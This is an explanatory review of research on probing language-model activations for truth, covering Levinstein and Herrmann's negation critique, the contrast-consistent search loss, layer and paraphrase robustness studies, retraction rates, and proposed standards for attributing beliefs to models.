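In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) started a dispute by negating the test sentences. They rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that trains a small neural network as a probe on statements about several topics, then tests it on a new topic. They changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers of Meta's LLaMA 30B. About half the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

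| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein describe the result for facts as a fall from over 80% to 40–60%.

The probes did not simply ignore the "not". A probe that ignored it would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right, so 82% accuracy would become 18%. The last column is more troubling because those probes did only slightly better than guessing on scientific facts, even though they had been trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on 550 negated statements about companies.

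Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the original probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but isn't truth. The feature might be "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". More varied training sentences would rule out the first. The other two are harder to exclude, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is fairly uncontroversial, and scientists accept most of those.

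### A loss that contains a matching criterion

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid labels in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of sentences, $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and looks for a probe that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min(p(x^+), p(x^-))^2$$

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that gives both sentences 0.5.

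Suppose a probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a score of 0.9 and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" a score of 0.3. The first term is $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$ and the second is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the loss is 0.13. Other pairs of scores give these results:

| Score for $x^+$ | Score for $x^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
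| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even if the model were only 60% confident, the probe would have a lower loss if it output 99%, so its scores can't serve as degrees of belief. Swapping the two scores also leaves the loss unchanged, which means the method can divide the sentences into two groups but can't determine which group is true.

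The loss assumes that exactly one sentence in each pair is true. This is a matching criterion, since it treats the two sentences as affirming and denying the same proposition. Some of the original pairs don't quite meet it. For example, Burns and colleagues paired the claim that a film review expresses a positive sentiment with the claim that it expresses a negative one, but a review can express neither. A probe that correctly gave both claims 0 would have a loss of 1. A useless probe that gave 1 to the first sentence of every pair and 0 to the second would have a loss of 0. If both sentences were false in 5% of pairs, a perfect truth probe would have an average loss of 0.05, while the useless probe's loss would still be 0.

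Levinstein and Herrmann found probes much like the useless one even with simple sentences and their negations. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy that was often above 80%, though only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as today's chatbots. On LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann got 50–57%. At one layer, the average loss was 0.003, and the scores averaged 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation and rescaling the rest, as Burns and colleagues had done, but enough traces of the negation remained for the probe to detect it.

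### Other features that are just as coherent

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a better way of hiding the "not" would solve the problem, because truth is not the only feature that obeys the laws of probability. Let $B(x)$ mean that most people believe $x$. For any coherent probabilities:

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } B(x)) + \Pr(\text{not } x, \text{ or not } B(x)) = 1$$

A probe could score $x^+$ by whether it is both true and widely believed, give $x^-$ one minus that score, and satisfy the first term of the loss perfectly.

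One could object that this probe applies different rules to the two sentences. If it gave 1 to either sentence only when that sentence was both true and widely believed, an obscure truth and its negation would both get 0, and the loss would be 1. So contrast-consistent search does exclude some features of this kind.

But it can't exclude all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention truth at some other possible world. In a novel where Sydney is the capital of Australia, exactly one of "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" is true. A probe that tracked truth in the novel would have no loss and would be wrong about Australia. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" wouldn't expose the error, because those words can follow the same rules in the novel. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument against the method in 2023.

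The argument shows that coherence alone can't identify truth, but experiments are needed to determine whether a model's activations contain these other features in a form that a simple probe could find.

### Stronger models and later layers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the models for the failures on negation. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

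| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model, so their ability to distinguish true from false depended on what the model had learned in training.

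The trend with capability is fairly convincing, but the threshold for success is low. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass but would be little help in finding out what a model believes. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at only one layer.

How well a truth probe handles negation depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negated statements well.

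An AUROC near 0 can't come from guessing. The most likely explanation is that the probe detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Paris and Australia don't belong together, so the true statement that Paris isn't in Australia got a low score. These probes therefore responded to a fact about the world but gave "Paris is in Australia" and its negation roughly the same score.

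A small model of the activations explains why the training data can't reveal this. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's total is:

$$s = t(g + nq)$$

Here $g$ is the strength of a signal that follows truth whatever the form of the sentence, and $q$ is the strength of one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". With $g = 1$ and $q = 4$, a true affirmative statement scores 5 and a true negated one scores −3. With $g = 4$ and $q = 1$, they score 5 and 3. Affirmative statements score the same in both cases, so a probe trained only on those could be relying on either signal. This is another case of what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

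Poulis and colleagues estimated both signals, using a method from Lennart Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, the reversing signal accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general signal for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general signal accounted for more. Bao and colleagues read their two 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where the two signals were equally strong. Some of the failures they attributed to limited capability may therefore have come from reading the models at too early a layer.

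For simple facts about cities, the original objection no longer holds in general, because a simple probe can track a proposition through negation if the model is capable enough and the researcher picks a suitable layer.

Some probes also work on sentences that are equivalent without being paraphrases. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true in the same circumstances as "Paris and Marseille are both in France". Probes trained only on statements about one city classified both kinds of sentence well, but did much worse when the list had five cities. This drop is only weak evidence that the probes track wordings, because the model may not have computed the count by the end of the sentence. Even a probe trained on the longer lists reached an AUROC of only 0.82.

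Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without this question were nearly orthogonal in the early and middle layers, and probes trained without the question failed at some layers on prompts that included it. Other format changes do less harm. Sturgeon and colleagues, who used a plain-text probe to study role-play, tested it on statements in a chat format and got AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models. They warn that such a probe may still track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

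### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree completely about whether probes survive paraphrase. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a fall from nearly 1 to 0.52–0.59. Both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions, but they did very different things with it:

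| | Cho and colleagues | Zolfaghari |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Correct and incorrect answers within one model | An "honest" and a "dishonest" version of a model |
| Models | Qwen2 7B | Five models, including Qwen2.5 7B |
| What the paraphrase changes | The start of the answer | The question |
| How | Adds a set phrase, such as "Simply put" | Replaces words, restructures the sentence, or translates it into another language and back |
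| AUROC with original wording | 0.94 on new questions | At least 0.9997 |
| AUROC with paraphrases | 0.926 | 0.52–0.59 |

Cho and colleagues report a drop of 7.2%, but they measure it from 0.998, the probe's score on the answers it was trained on. Most of that drop comes from moving to new questions. The probe for this model scored 0.94 in its usual test on new questions, so the set phrases barely lowered its score.

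It would be surprising if openers like "Simply put" had a larger effect. "Canberra" and "Simply put, Canberra" express the same proposition in reply to the same question on any sensible view. They also end in the same word, and the probe reads the activations at the last token, where little has changed. This test can rule out that the probe depends on how an answer opens, but not that it would be affected by a real change of vocabulary or grammar.

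Zolfaghari's rewordings are much closer to what people usually mean by a paraphrase, but the probe learned to distinguish two versions of a model by their activations, not to classify statements as true or false within a single model. For each model, Zolfaghari trained one version on correct answers and another on plausible incorrect ones, and doesn't claim that the dishonest version knew the right answers.

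Other results suggest that wording wasn't the main reason for the fall. The same probes transferred to a separate set of exam questions, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, with AUROCs above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the fifth. It would be strange for a probe to work on new questions but fail on familiar ones in different words. How heavily the questions were reworded also made almost no difference. For each model, the AUROC after replacing individual words was within 0.02 of the AUROC after translating the whole question into another language and back.

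A change in the models could explain both results. Zolfaghari trained each version by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and acknowledges that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main test. Training an adapter leaves a strong trace in the activations, and another probe could distinguish two adapters trained on random data, which did not differ in honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99. If the main probe had partly learned to recognise its own pair of adapters, it would work on any questions put to that pair and fail on a new pair, even with the original wording.

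Zolfaghari found that the direction separating the random adapters had little in common with the one separating honest from dishonest versions. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because every pair of adapters could leave a different trace. A better control would be to ask the models used in the paraphrase test the same 106 questions in their original wording. An AUROC near 1 would show that rewording caused the fall, while one near 0.55 would show that it didn't.

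Cho and colleagues probably saw almost no change because of how they defined a paraphrase. The definition of a paraphrase explains much less of the fall that Zolfaghari saw. The choice of model probably explains little of the gap, since both studies included closely related Qwen models of about the same size. A direct comparison would test both kinds of probe on both kinds of paraphrase, using the same models. It should also include pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "The Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda" and its version with the rivers swapped. A probe that ignored word order would pass many paraphrase tests but give these two sentences the same score.

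### Changing what else counts as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) keeps the test sentences the same and varies which other statements count as true. It uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others are about invented things that no model should have read about, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

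In one version of the test, the researchers retrain a probe with a group of these statements relabelled as true. In the other, they put 100 of the statements into the prompt and ask the model whether an ordinary true statement is true, false or neither. Both versions measure the retraction rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before the change and rejected after it}}{\text{true statements accepted before the change}}$$

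If a probe accepted 900 true statements at first and rejected 90 of them after retraining, the retraction rate would be 10%. Across 21 models and three subjects, unfamiliar inventions generally caused more retractions than familiar fiction. When the statements were in the prompt, the rate was often above 50%.

The two versions measure different things. Retraining a probe moves the boundary it draws through the model's activations for the test sentences, but the model and those activations stay the same. A retraction in this version means that the activations for a real fact lie close to those for invented statements. This is a reason to distrust the boundary, but it doesn't show that a belief has changed.

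The prompt can change the model's answer. But the researchers count "neither true nor false" as a retraction, and after a hundred claims about places that don't exist, it might be unclear whether the next question is about the real world.

The relabelling also raises the question of whether the sentence about "Norminsk" expresses a proposition. On Russell's view, the name contributes nothing, so the sentence expresses no complete proposition, and labelling it true would require the probe to detect truth where there is none. On Frege's view, the sentence could still express a thought.

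### Four standards for a belief

Since neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They don't all depend on matching in the same way:

| Standard | What it requires | What a researcher must assume about matching |
|---|---|---|
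| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know about | Only that each sentence has the right label |
| Coherence | The beliefs are logically consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences with "and", "or" and "not" | Which sentences mean the same, and which deny or follow from others |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across different subjects | Nothing about sameness of meaning, but something about what counts as a different subject |
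| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to output | Which outputs should change if the belief changes |

Judging a probe by its accuracy requires the weakest assumption, but a probe can score well by predicting truths that aren't among the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The person could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs.

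In Cho and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, a simple classifier of Qwen2 7B's activations separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93. When the model was asked whether an answer was true, the probability it gave had an AUROC of 0.48. The model may represent the truth but repeat a common misconception anyway. Or it may believe the misconception, and the classifier may have picked up signs of a myth that the model doesn't use. If the model's default belief is what counts, the classifier is measuring something else. Slocum and colleagues' probes of implanted facts raised the same doubt, since two of them classified similar falsehoods differently.

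Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, coherence depends most on a criterion for when two sentences express the same proposition. They want to measure a model's belief about the state of the world a sentence describes, however the sentence is worded. This is close to the possible-worlds view of propositions, which, applied strictly, would require a probe to give every theorem of mathematics the same score. Because their standards can be met to different degrees, they can accept a model that fails to recognise a difficult theorem. But a researcher still has to decide which failures reflect an incoherent representation and which reflect ordinary ignorance, and a probe's score isn't enough to tell them apart.

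Uniformity is easier to test, and the evidence on it is mixed. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on three other sets of questions. One reason could be that the true answer on TruthfulQA is often the one that contradicts popular opinion, which isn't so for ordinary questions. Training on several sets together raised the averages to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Poor transfer to negated sentences is a failure of uniformity if those sentences form a separate class of statements, and a failure of coherence if they deny the same propositions that the affirmative ones assert.

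Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's answers change. Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2 7B's activations along the direction their probe had found. The model answered 61% of new TruthfulQA questions wrongly at one extreme of the shift and 52% at the other. Shifting the activations in a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore has a small effect on the model's answers.

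Even so, a direction could change the answers to TruthfulQA questions without working as a belief elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and then asking what to carry in the rain. If the model uses that representation as a belief, it might now choose a newspaper over an umbrella. Like other consequence tests, this one needs background assumptions, such as that the model hasn't just memorised that people carry umbrellas when it rains. A researcher could make the test more informative by altering the activations for one wording of the claim and asking about the rain in several other wordings. If the advice changed in all of them, that would be much better evidence of a belief about umbrellas than a high AUROC on a list of sentences.
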